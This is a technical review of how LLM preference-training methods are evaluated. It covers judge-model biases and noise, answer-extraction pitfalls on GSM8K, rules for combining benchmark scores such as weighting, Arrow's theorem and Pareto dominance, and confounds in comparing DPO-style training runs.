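The correlation of 0.999 probably overstates the role of style. In each comparison, the judge gave all five grades and the verdict in a single reply. People who rate someone on several qualities at once often let a general impression influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. A judge model could do the same, in which case its "style" grade would mostly reflect how good it found the answer overall. Grading style last, immediately before the verdict, may also have raised the correlation, but not by much, since conciseness was graded just before style and had almost no correlation with the verdict.

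Feuer and colleagues' own factor analysis of GPT-4o's grades supports the idea that it grades from a general impression. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated ones. Correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one hidden variable, which the team named "quality" (loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81). The instructions also blur the criteria, because they define correctness to include following any style or formatting request. So the experiment gives good evidence that judges do not separate the criteria, but much weaker evidence that they put style above correctness.

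The correlation of 0.881 for correctness is high, but including a model as weak as OPT-125M will have raised it, since such a model does badly on nearly everything. The correlation for safety is lower because most of the models had almost identical safety scores. Presumably, few of the questions gave them a chance to do anything unsafe. The safety figure therefore doesn't show how a judge would treat a dangerous answer.

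The second experiment is harder to explain away, because it changed the answers themselves and used only the overall verdict. Its weakness is that the faults differ in size. In the published example, the factual error affects one line of the dozens in the answer about the CSV and PDF chatbot, which now recommends formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version changes nearly every line and also drops the names of some recommended software. A fairer test would put errors into as many sentences as the sarcasm affects.

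The result for short answers is more telling because the judge cut the score by 63% despite instructions to reward conciseness and even to expect short answers to be more correct. Some loss was fair, since the rewriting removed useful tips along with the padding.

Superficial changes to answers did not always raise the judge's score. When Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers to make them look more authoritative, the score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary. They used only Arena-Hard-Auto in their experiments and warn that other judge benchmarks may behave differently.

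### Verdicts that the criteria do not explain

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, returned to the same benchmark and the same five criteria, but they analysed individual verdicts instead of each model's average. They tried to predict the overall verdict $o$ from the five grades $f_1$ to $f_5$:

$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

The weights $\beta_j$ are those that best fit the judge's verdicts, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the verdict that the grades don't explain. A second version adds squares and products of the grades, in case the judge combines them nonlinearly. If a judge really bases its verdict on the criteria, $\varepsilon$ should be small.

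The five grades often left a large share of the variance unexplained: 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The last two are open models that reason at length before they answer. With the reasoning switched off, the unexplained share rose to about 60% for QwQ and about 90% for DeepSeek.

The 0.999 for style therefore applies only to averages. On single comparisons, even GPT-4o-mini's five grades together have a correlation of only 0.86 with its verdict. When Feuer, Tseng and colleagues ran the same regression on the final rankings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. They attribute this to the Bradley-Terry step, which they say hides the underlying uncertainty. Averaging is probably the larger cause, because random deviations cancel out over 1,000 verdicts. When every model is compared only with the baseline, the Bradley-Terry fit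 is little more than a weighted share of wins.

The same study partly checked for the halo effect by having judges grade the criteria one at a time instead of all at once. The raw scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models did not, so grading all the criteria in a single reply can't be the main reason for the ranking. A halo is still possible, since a judge that grades only correctness also reads the tone of the answer. In most cases, the scores for different criteria were nearly interchangeable, with correlations above 0.93. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in other uses of LLM judges, which often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

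The unexplained part of a judge's choices may be random, or the judge may be consistently applying a criterion that isn't on the list, such as length. Running the same comparison twice helps to separate the two, because only random choices should change.

### Retests with newer judges

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran that test on Arena-Hard v2.0, a later version of the benchmark with 500 new questions on coding and mathematics. She kept the answers of two models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, fixed and had GPT-4.1 judge them three times under identical conditions. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between two runs, however, the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on an average of 21.2% of the questions. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of questions. The score barely moved because about as many changes helped one model as the other.

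Some of a judge's verdict is therefore random, but most of it isn't. Yorke also chose two models that were almost equally good, so close calls were common. With a larger gap between the models, fewer outcomes would probably change.

In one variation, which bears on the question of style and substance, she told the judge to put factual and technical accuracy first, even if the other answer was more helpful. If GPT-4.1 had been favoring well-written answers despite their errors, this might have changed the score noticeably. The score fell by 0.49 points, well within the margin of error, although slightly more questions changed outcome than in a plain rerun. Perhaps the judge was already weighting accuracy heavily, or the two models were about equally accurate, or the instruction had little effect. Her data aren't enough to tell, because she had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with.

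Yorke also replaced the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score differed from GPT-4.1's by only 0.18 points, but it gave a different outcome on 38.3% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 between two runs of GPT-4.1, 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude, and 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats such differences between judges as a problem of validity, since a score can change while the answers stay the same.

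The size of these shifts matters more than the individual verdicts when comparing training methods. In Yorke's three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th on the benchmark's leaderboard of 28 models, because several models scored within about two points of it. A new method that leads an old one by two points might lose its lead with another judge.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested how often verdicts flip when the text contains informal wording or odd punctuation, and found that newer and larger judges tended to be steadier. Informal wording changed about 12% of a Llama judge's verdicts, but each kind of disturbance changed only about 2% of a GPT judge's. Formatting seems to affect verdicts more, at least for judges from 2023 to 2025. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) found that four such judges were fairly sensitive to formatting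 on Arena-Hard-Auto, though the degree varied considerably between them. None of these studies repeated the experiment with factual errors, so they don't show whether newer judges are stricter about false statements.

### The defence from human votes

The main argument for LLM judges is that their rankings resemble people's. Feuer and colleagues checked this by comparing four leaderboards. Chatbot Arena uses human votes, Arena-Hard-Auto uses an LLM judge, and LiveBench and HELM consist mostly of questions with known answers.

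| Pair of leaderboards | Correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

The judge follows human votes fairly closely. It agrees less well with the ground-truth tests than people do, which suggests that it exaggerates whatever makes popular answers differ from correct ones. But the table covers only eight models, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96, and for 0.40 from about −0.42 to 0.86. The pattern is plausible, but it might not hold for another eight models.

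Even if a judge's scores correlate reliably with human votes, the judge may share the voters' mistakes. People also tend to prefer longer answers, and they can't always spot errors in subjects they don't know. This doesn't undermine a claim that users will like a model, but it makes agreement with votes weak support for a claim that a method makes models more truthful or less harmful. A judge can also match human votes more easily when comparing a strong model with a weak one than when comparing two versions of the same model trained with DPO and KTO, which is the kind of comparison needed to evaluate methods.

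Reporting raw agreement can make judges look better than they are. If two verdicts are equally common, a judge that guesses will agree with people half the time. An agreement of 65% then corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.30. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments and found gaps of 33 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa. Some judges gave very repeatable verdicts but had a severe bias towards one position. Repeatability therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

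Agreement may also decline once developers start to train for it. University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes this point about search systems, where the same model often helps build a system and then grades it. Preference optimisation has a similar overlap when a language model chooses the preferred answers for training and a related model judges the result. The trained model may then score higher because it has learned the judge's preferences.

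### Correcting for length

The best-known bias of LLM judges, and the one researchers have done most to correct, is a preference for long answers. In the original AlpacaEval, developers could raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a correction that estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

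The method leaves the answers alone and adjusts the verdicts statistically. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form, the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline on instruction $x$ is:

$$P = \sigma\big(\theta_m + \phi_m d + \psi_{m,x}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta_m$ is the model's general quality, $d$ measures how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, $\phi_m$ is the effect of that extra length, and $\psi_{m,x}$ adjusts for how well the model handles this instruction. After fitting the regression, one sets $d$ to zero and averages the predictions over all the instructions. For example, if $\theta_m$ and $\psi_{m,x}$ were both 0 on a typical instruction and the length term were 0.85, the raw win rate would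 be 70% and the length-controlled win rate would be 50%.

The length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, a clear improvement if human votes are the standard. One weakness is that extra length sometimes comes from useful content. A reply that explains how to replace a smoke alarm's battery and how to test the alarm afterwards is longer than one that explains only the replacement. The regression may attribute part of the longer reply's advantage to length and remove it.

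The second is that the regression can only estimate the effect of length if a model's answers vary in length. If nearly all of them are much longer than the baseline's, there is no way to tell whether the model wins because its answers are long or because they are good. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this and suggests asking models for some longer and some shorter answers when the natural variation is too small. This matters for preference optimisation because some methods make answers longer in general.

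Length control does not adjust for other features of style. Arena-Hard v2.0 adds "style control", which applies a similar adjustment to formatting as well as length and is now part of the benchmark's official settings. Statistical corrections like these can only adjust for features that someone has thought of and can count, and tone is much harder to count than words or headings.

### How answer keys fail

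A test with known answers avoids most of these problems, but a program still has to find the answer in the model's text. This is usually easy in a multiple-choice test, but harder when the model works through a problem in its own words and has to end with an exact answer, as in about 2,000 of SOS-Bench's items.

Li shows how much can go wrong at this step. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, has 1,319 test questions, each with a number as the answer. The software Li used can find that number in a response in two ways. Strict matching accepts only a number that follows four hash signs, as in GSM8K's own solutions. Flexible extraction takes the last number in the response. If the correct answer is 42, a response that ends "so the garden has 42 plants" passes only under flexible extraction. A response that gives 42 after the hash signs and then adds "that is 7 in each row" passes under strict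 matching but fails under flexible extraction, which takes 7 as the answer.

The choice between strict matching and flexible extraction made a large difference for one model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Before Li trained it further, the same set of responses scored 10.69% (141 correct answers) under strict matching and 62.93% (830) under flexible extraction. The model's main problem was the format of its answers, but anyone who saw only the strict score would think it could hardly do school mathematics.

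The two rules also lead to opposite conclusions about whether training helped. SFT raised the model's score under strict matching from 10.69% to 18.04% but lowered its score under flexible extraction from 62.93% to 44.28%. DPO had much the same effect. Most likely, training taught the model something about the format and made it worse at reaching or presenting the right answer. But the flexible score would also fall if the trained model just wrote more text after its answer, and distinguishing these explanations requires reading a sample of the responses.

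Flexible extraction sometimes gives a lower score than strict matching. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with SimPO scored 85.82% under strict matching, first among five methods, and 80.97% under flexible extraction, which placed it fourth. Li attributes the higher strict score to SimPO's excellent formatting, but good formatting alone can't produce such a gap, because flexible extraction would also accept a correctly formatted number at the end of a response. In at least 64 responses, the right number must have appeared after the hash signs while flexible extraction picked out something else, most likely a later number.

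Extraction can also fail with LLM judges, because a program has to find the verdict in the judge's reply. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues counted a missing verdict as a tie, which pulls a model's score towards 50%. This would hardly have mattered in Yorke's main experiment, where only 4 of 17,000 replies had no readable verdict.

Extraction errors are easy to find and correct. If a developer saves the responses, anyone can apply both rules in seconds, and a gap of 52 points is an obvious sign of a problem. A judge's preference for a friendly tone can't be seen in the score, and measuring it took an experiment with deliberately altered answers.

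## Combining many scores into one result

SOS-Bench gives every model 152,380 marks, which a developer has to summarize to compare two training methods. Most benchmark designers take an average. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, call this an unspoken convention and propose voting rules as an alternative. With either method, the designer has to decide how much each test counts, and two sensible rules can produce different winners from the same scores.

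### Averages and their weights

The usual averages all have the same form:

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\, s_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. Pooling all items gives a test with $n_j$ of the $N$ items a weight of $n_j/N$. Averaging $T$ tests equally gives each one a weight of $1/T$. Averaging $G$ groups equally gives each group $1/G$, which the designer still has to divide among the tests inside it. For SOS-Bench, the three rules produce these weights:

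| Rule | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all items | 14.8% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Average tests equally | 41.7% | 8.3% | 50.0% |
| Average groups equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Pooling makes the best use of the data if every item is equally important, but it gives longer tests more influence just because they are long. Averaging tests equally avoids this, but the result then depends on what counts as one test. The middle row treats the six parts of LiveBench as separate tests, which makes 24 in all. If the five parts in the knowledge group counted as one test, the weight of world knowledge would fall from 42% to 30% without any change to the questions. Equal averaging also gives each item in a short test much more weight. One item in SGXSTest, which has 100, would weigh as much as 585 items in BBQ.

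One of the models in SOS-Bench is a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. Feuer and colleagues scored it before and after DPO. The last two rows combine their scores in two ways:

| | SFT only | SFT and DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 23.2 | 21.4 | −1.8 |
| Instruction following | 41.4 | 39.4 | −2.0 |
| Safety | 47.9 | 48.5 | +0.6 |
| Groups averaged equally | 37.5 | 36.4 | −1.1 |
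| All items pooled | 44.2 | 44.4 | +0.2 |

DPO lowers the combined score under equal group weights and raises it very slightly under pooling. A gain requires safety to carry at least three-quarters of the weight. Few people would choose that weighting deliberately, but pooling produces it automatically.

The two rules disagree only because the table uses the higher of DPO's two published safety scores. With the lower one, 46.8, every set of weights shows a loss (1.6 points with equal groups and 1.2 with pooling).

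Feuer and colleagues give no overall score, so they never set weights between groups. Within each group they appear to pool the items, although their description, an average of "normalized accuracies (by the size of the test set)", is ambiguous. Their margin of error for safety is about 0.3 points, which is what pooling 129,090 items would produce. An equal average of the twelve safety tests would have a margin of about 1.1 points, because the shortest tests are so imprecise.

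If the safety score was calculated by pooling items, three tests (BBQ, SALAD-Bench and JailbreakHub) determine 81% of it. A model that failed every item in XSTest, the main check on excessive refusal, would score only 0.35 points lower on safety than one that passed them all.

Weights also affect how easily a developer can cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's datasets as a way to manipulate the combined ranking, and assigns each dataset a cost. The rule for combining scores affects which datasets are worth training on. Raising a model's BBQ score by 10 points would add 3.8 points to a pooled SOS-Bench average but only 0.4 points to an equal average of the 24 tests.

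### Putting tests on a common scale

A score of 55% is poor on a test with two options per question and respectable on a test with ten. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing correctly. Its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)c$. Solving for $k$ gives the usual correction for chance:

$$k = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

With two options, 55% becomes 10%. With ten, it becomes 50%.

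Subtracting $c$ lowers every model's score by the same amount, so it can't affect the ranking. Dividing by $1-c$ can change the ranking because it multiplies the differences between models by 2 on a two-option test but by only 1.11 on a ten-option test. Correcting for chance therefore gives more weight to tests that are easy to guess. This is reasonable if models guess when they don't know the answer, because lucky guesses then shrink the differences between their scores.

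The correction doesn't work for every test in SOS-Bench. On WMDP, where wrong answers count as safe, guessing earns 75%, and a model that knows a fair amount of biology might score 45%. The formula would turn this into −120%, and one such result could outweigh good scores on several other tests. Rescaling WMDP would require a different zero point.

Even when tests share a common scale and have equal weights, those on which the models' scores differ more have more influence on the average. The six versions of the UltraChat model differ by up to 5.4 points on safety but only 2.3 on knowledge, so in an equal average of the groups, safety can separate two models by up to 1.8 points and knowledge by up to 0.8. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, warn that one test can dominate an average in this way. They add that an average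 rewards progress on tests where progress is easy.

### Ranks and pairwise wins

Ranks avoid the problem of scale. Each test puts the models in order, and the designer combines the orders instead of the scores. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of model $i$ on test $j$, with 1 the best, the mean rank is:

$$\bar r_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} r_{ij}$$

HELM instead uses a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tests. A model wins a comparison when it gets the better score on a test, so no judge is involved. Win rate and mean rank give the same ranking when there are no ties. A model with rank $r$ among $M$ models on a test beats $M - r$ of them, so a model $i$ with mean rank $\bar r_i$ has a win rate of $(M - \bar r_i)/M$ if we divide by $M$, as Zhang and Hardt do.

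Pairwise majority compares two models at a time. Model A beats model B if A does better on more of the tests, regardless of how the other models did.

These rules produce results that differ in almost every respect when applied to the six versions of the UltraChat model, with the three group scores as the "tests". IPO and R-DPO are methods related to DPO. For DPO, the table uses the lower safety score, which comes from the same set of results as the others.

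| Preference method | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Place: items pooled | Place: equal groups | Place: mean rank | Place: pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| R-DPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
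| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Pooling the items ranks IPO first and ORPO last, and pairwise majority reverses their positions. ORPO's model leads the SFT model by 0.4 points on knowledge and 1.5 on instructions, but trails it by 4.8 on safety. Pairwise majority counts this as two wins to one for ORPO, regardless of the size of the safety loss, while pooling gives safety 85% of the weight.

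Ranks discard the size of the gaps between models, which a developer may care about, and they exaggerate very small gaps. DPO's lead of 0.1 points over IPO on knowledge counts as much as IPO's lead of 0.6 points over the SFT model on safety. Ranks are therefore a poor way to combine scores when many models are nearly tied, as versions of one model often are.

### Arrow's theorem

Ranking rules also have a deeper problem, which Zhang and Hardt illustrate with an example from the theory of voting. Tests take the place of voters and models the place of candidates. Nine tests rank three models as follows:

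- four tests: A, B, C
- three tests: B, C, A
- two tests: C, A, B

Under pairwise majority, A beats B on six tests, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. These results form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. Using the win rate avoids the cycle: A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7.

Now a model D enters, and every test ranks it directly below B. A's total rises to 16 wins and B's to 19 (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, which doesn't change the order). Adding D has moved B ahead of A, even though each test still ranks A and B in the same order as before. A developer could exploit this by entering a slightly weaker copy of its own model. In a comparison of training methods, it could happen by accident, since many of the newer methods are small variations on DPO.

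The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based on rankings alone can avoid all such faults. With three or more models, and tests that may rank them in any way, no rule can meet these four conditions together:

- The rule always produces a consistent ranking, without cycles.
- If every test puts A above B, the combined ranking does too.
- The combined order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B.
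- No single test decides the whole ranking.

Pairwise majority breaks the first condition, and mean rank breaks the third. Using only one test satisfies the first three but breaks the fourth.

The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because an average uses the size of each difference as well as its direction. Adding D to the benchmark doesn't change the averages of A and B. But the designer must then decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another, a decision that using ranks was meant to avoid.

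### When majorities give a usable ranking

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is too pessimistic for real benchmarks, where the rankings tend to follow a pattern. They use HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They treat different measurements on the same subject, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as the voters, so their results apply only by analogy when the voters are tests.

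Several patterns of preference rule out cycles. The best known is single-peakedness, which means the models can be lined up so that every voter has a favourite position and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. If the models are in order of size, for example, those at the small end may score best on running time, while those nearer the large end score best on accuracy. With an odd number of voters, pairwise majority then always gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions.

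Across 198,702 combinations of models, measurements and subjects, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The rate depended heavily on how similar the measurements used as voters were. Three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, but one measure of accuracy with two of efficiency did so only 80.8% of the time. The groups in SOS-Bench are closer to the second case, since safety and knowledge often favor different models. Even so, the six UltraChat models happen to produce no cycle.

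These figures come mostly from sets of three to five models. When Gordienko and colleagues searched the full list for any cycle among accuracy and efficiency measures, they found one in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one irrelevant model, with lower accuracy than the rest, reversed the order of two others under mean rank. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

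They advise trying pairwise majority first and publishing the ranking if it has no cycle. If it has one, a single model may still beat all the others. If none does, the designer can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 gave a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the original list.

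### Diversity and stability

A suite of similar tests adds little to what one of them would show. Using more varied tests covers more but makes the ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt measured this trade-off on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates.

They measured diversity by how much the tests disagree in their rankings, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for unrelated rankings. To measure the stability of averages, they calculated what would happen if some of the correct answers in a test's key were replaced with random ones. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the key survives, the expected score becomes:

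$$s'_{ij} = \alpha_j s_{ij} + (1 - \alpha_j)\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the score on the randomised items, which is the same for every model. Zhang and Hardt call the change irrelevant because it preserves the order of the models on each test. But the combined ranking now depends on $\sum_j \alpha_j s_{ij}$, so randomising half of a test's answer key has the same effect on the ranking as halving the test's weight. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the values of $\alpha_j$ that disrupt the ranking most and, for win rates, for the most disruptive set of weaker models to add.

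More diverse benchmarks were less stable. Diversity correlated with the share of model pairs that could change order, at 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. An early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common-sense questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and more than half of its pairs could change order. GLUE, an older suite of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and about a tenth of its pairs could.

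Part of this result is inevitable, because no choice of weights can change the ranking if every test ranks the models in the same order. The figures also describe the worst case, in which a test may lose 99% of its weight or more, which few designers would consider an irrelevant change. A milder version of the search is more worrying, because one of the 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move by about 45 places when every test kept at least half its weight. Many of those models had similar scores, so small changes could move them a long way.

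In alignment, safety tests with the same label often give conflicting results. Removing the conflicting tests would make the ranking more stable but might also remove the only test of some kind of harm, so a designer can't choose tests for stability alone.

### Pareto dominance

A designer can also decline to rank models unless the scores settle the matter. Model A Pareto-dominates model B if A is at least as good in every group and better in at least one:

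$$s_{Ag} \ge s_{Bg} \text{ for every group } g, \quad \text{and} \quad s_{Ag} > s_{Bg} \text{ for at least one}$$

Dominance is close to SOS-Bench's definition of "better aligned", which requires a significant lead in all three groups. If A dominates B, A has the higher weighted average under any set of positive weights.

In the table of six models, R-DPO and DPO cannot come first under any weights because the SFT model beats both in every group. Each of the other four wins under some set of weights. The SFT model wins when the three groups are weighted equally, IPO when all items are pooled, and ORPO when only knowledge counts. KTO wins when knowledge gets a tenth of the weight and the other two groups share the rest equally. Feuer and colleagues conclude that no preference method dominates the SFT model, and this holds for either value of DPO's safety score.

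Dominance becomes rarer as the number of scores grows. For unrelated scores, the share of pairs with a dominant model falls from a quarter with three groups to one in 16 with five. With the 24 separate tests in SOS-Bench, it would be almost zero. Designers therefore have to apply the rule to groups, and then the weights inside each group matter again. For example, whether IPO counts as safer than the SFT model depends mostly on BBQ and SALAD-Bench.

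### Agreement with other benchmarks

Designers often defend a combined ranking by showing that it agrees with the rankings from other benchmarks. Perlitz and colleagues built BenchBench in 2024 to standardise this check. (Zhang and Hardt use the same name for their own software, which measures diversity and stability.) The user chooses several benchmarks and combines their results into a reference. BenchBench then measures how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models agrees with that reference. Its scores, unlike correlations, can exceed 1 because they rate a benchmark's agreement relative to that of other benchmarks.

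The choice of reference has a large effect. Feuer and colleagues first used four benchmarks based mainly on known answers as the reference, including HELM and LiveBench. The best score was 2.2, and no preference benchmark scored above 0.69. When they instead used four preference benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, the best score was 1.8, and the best benchmark with known answers scored 1.4.

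A low agreement score can show that a new benchmark measures something unusual, but not whether that is a fault. A test of a safety risk should disagree with established benchmarks that ignore that risk. Feuer and colleagues likewise point out that agreement scores can't show which of the two families of benchmark to trust.

### Fitting the weights to preferences

If the aim is to predict which models people will prefer, one can learn the weights from data. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, did this with results from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They gave every question its own weight, so a model's score is $A_i = \sum_q w_q x_{iq}$, where $x_{iq}$ is its mark on question $q$. They chose the weights that minimise:

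$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_{i \succ k} \log\big(1 + e^{-(A_i - A_k)}\big)$$

The sum covers every pair in which model $i$ is preferred to model $k$. Each term equals $-\log\sigma(A_i - A_k)$, which has the same form as the DPO loss and is large when the less preferred model has the higher score.

Gutierrez and colleagues simulated the preferences by having reward models score the models' answers to IFEval for helpfulness or honesty, and used the results as the target ranking. They kept IFEval out of the benchmark, which left 21,065 questions and 4,364 models. In one experiment they fitted the weights on models below 30 billion parameters and tested them on larger ones. The table shows the results for helpfulness with two reward models, ArmoRM and one based on GPT-2. Random guessing would get about 50% of pairs right.

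| Scoring of the larger models | ArmoRM: pairs in the right order | ArmoRM: rank correlation | GPT-2: pairs in the right order | GPT-2: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 60.5% | 0.33 | 47.7% | 0.05 |
| Best single task | 67.8% | 0.50 | 60.6% | 0.27 |
| Fitted weights | 76.5% | 0.71 | 63.7% | 0.39 |

Fitted weights clearly improved the prediction for ArmoRM, but using only the task out of 52 that best matched the target achieved almost half of the gain in pairs. For the GPT-2 target, rank correlation improved less, and the final ranking still predicted the target only weakly. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that reweighting requires a benchmark already somewhat related to the target.

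It also needs data on about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions when nobody knows in advance which are informative. Methods for selecting the most informative questions cut the number of questions to 1,500 with little or no loss. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers identified the right 20 only by trying many subsets and checking the results. They found no way to choose them beforehand from a model's family or generation.

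Fitting the weights to reward model scores means the benchmark is no longer independent of the reward models. If they score a polite tone above accuracy, the fitted benchmark will give more weight to questions that polite models happen to get right. It will then reproduce the reward models' mistake, although the reason for using questions with known answers was to expose such mistakes.

The weights also no longer show how important each question is. A chemistry question may get a high weight because models that answer it correctly also tend to write pleasant replies. The formula also allows negative weights, which would make a model lose points for a correct answer. The correlations behind the weights come from thousands of models of many sizes and origins, and they might not hold among six versions of one model that differ only in their preference training.

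Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may not capture the variety of human preferences. They also concede that fitting the weights requires a reliable target ranking, and that anyone who has one may not need another benchmark. The fitted weights are most useful for models that nobody has ranked yet, provided they resemble the models used for fitting.

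## Holding the training constant

Benchmark scores, however they are combined, measure finished checkpoints, and a checkpoint's score depends on everything that went into it. To attribute a three-point lead to SimPO, a researcher has to train a second model with DPO and keep everything else the same. This is difficult because the methods need different data, take different amounts of computing time and respond differently to the same settings.

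### What the models have to share

Both models have to start from the same checkpoint. A stronger checkpoint can improve results more than a better method does, as it did for Meng and colleagues' Llama models, and the choice of checkpoint can change which method wins. *Insights into Alignment* (2024) compared methods on a pretrained model without SFT, a model after SFT, and a finished assistant. Without the SFT stage, KTO and a related method called CPO still performed comparably on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but DPO did not, so a comparison that skips SFT puts DPO at a disadvantage.

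Finished assistants are convenient starting points, but their makers don't always disclose the training. Meng and colleagues could not tell whether the Llama and Mistral assistants they used had gone through SFT alone or preference optimisation as well. If an assistant has already had a lot of DPO, more DPO may add little, and a different method could look better than it is.

The SFT stage also has to match. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO in its usual single stage and got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When they ran SFT first and then used only the preference part of ORPO's loss, the win rate rose to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Adding an SFT stage alone didn't help, since ORPO's full loss after SFT gave 13.4%. Someone comparing standard ORPO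 with standard DPO would have found a gap of almost nine points and might have attributed it to ORPO's way of contrasting two answers, even though that works about as well as DPO's.

The amount of SFT data matters less, as long as there is enough. Every method in the same study reached at least 95% of its full score with 5–10% of UltraChat's roughly 208,000 conversations. With less than that, DPO and IPO did better than the methods without a reference model, so using too little SFT data would change the ranking.

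Preference data can differ even when two teams use the same prompts, because the answers may come from different models. DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset. If another model wrote them, training may mostly change the probabilities of text that the trained model would rarely produce. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that DPO improved when the dataset matched the model's own output more closely. For their tests on finished assistants, Meng and colleagues therefore had each assistant write five answers to every prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a preference pair. The results improved significantly when they switched to a stronger reward model, although the method stayed the same.

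Computing time is harder to equalise. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li got the best GSM8K score, 58.0%, with SGRPO, a form of GRPO. SFT scored 54.4%. But an SGRPO run took 2.8 GPU-hours and an SFT run took 0.23, so a developer could have trained 12 SFT models with different settings in the same time and kept the best. Which method is better therefore depends on whether computing time counts.

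Longer training can also create a lead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model in three rounds, each starting from the result of the last. Its win rate against the SFT model was 85.5% after one round and 93.8% after three, while a model trained with one round of DPO reached 82.2%. A team that gave its new method three rounds and DPO one would report a lead of almost 12 points, although the lead after one round each is about 3.

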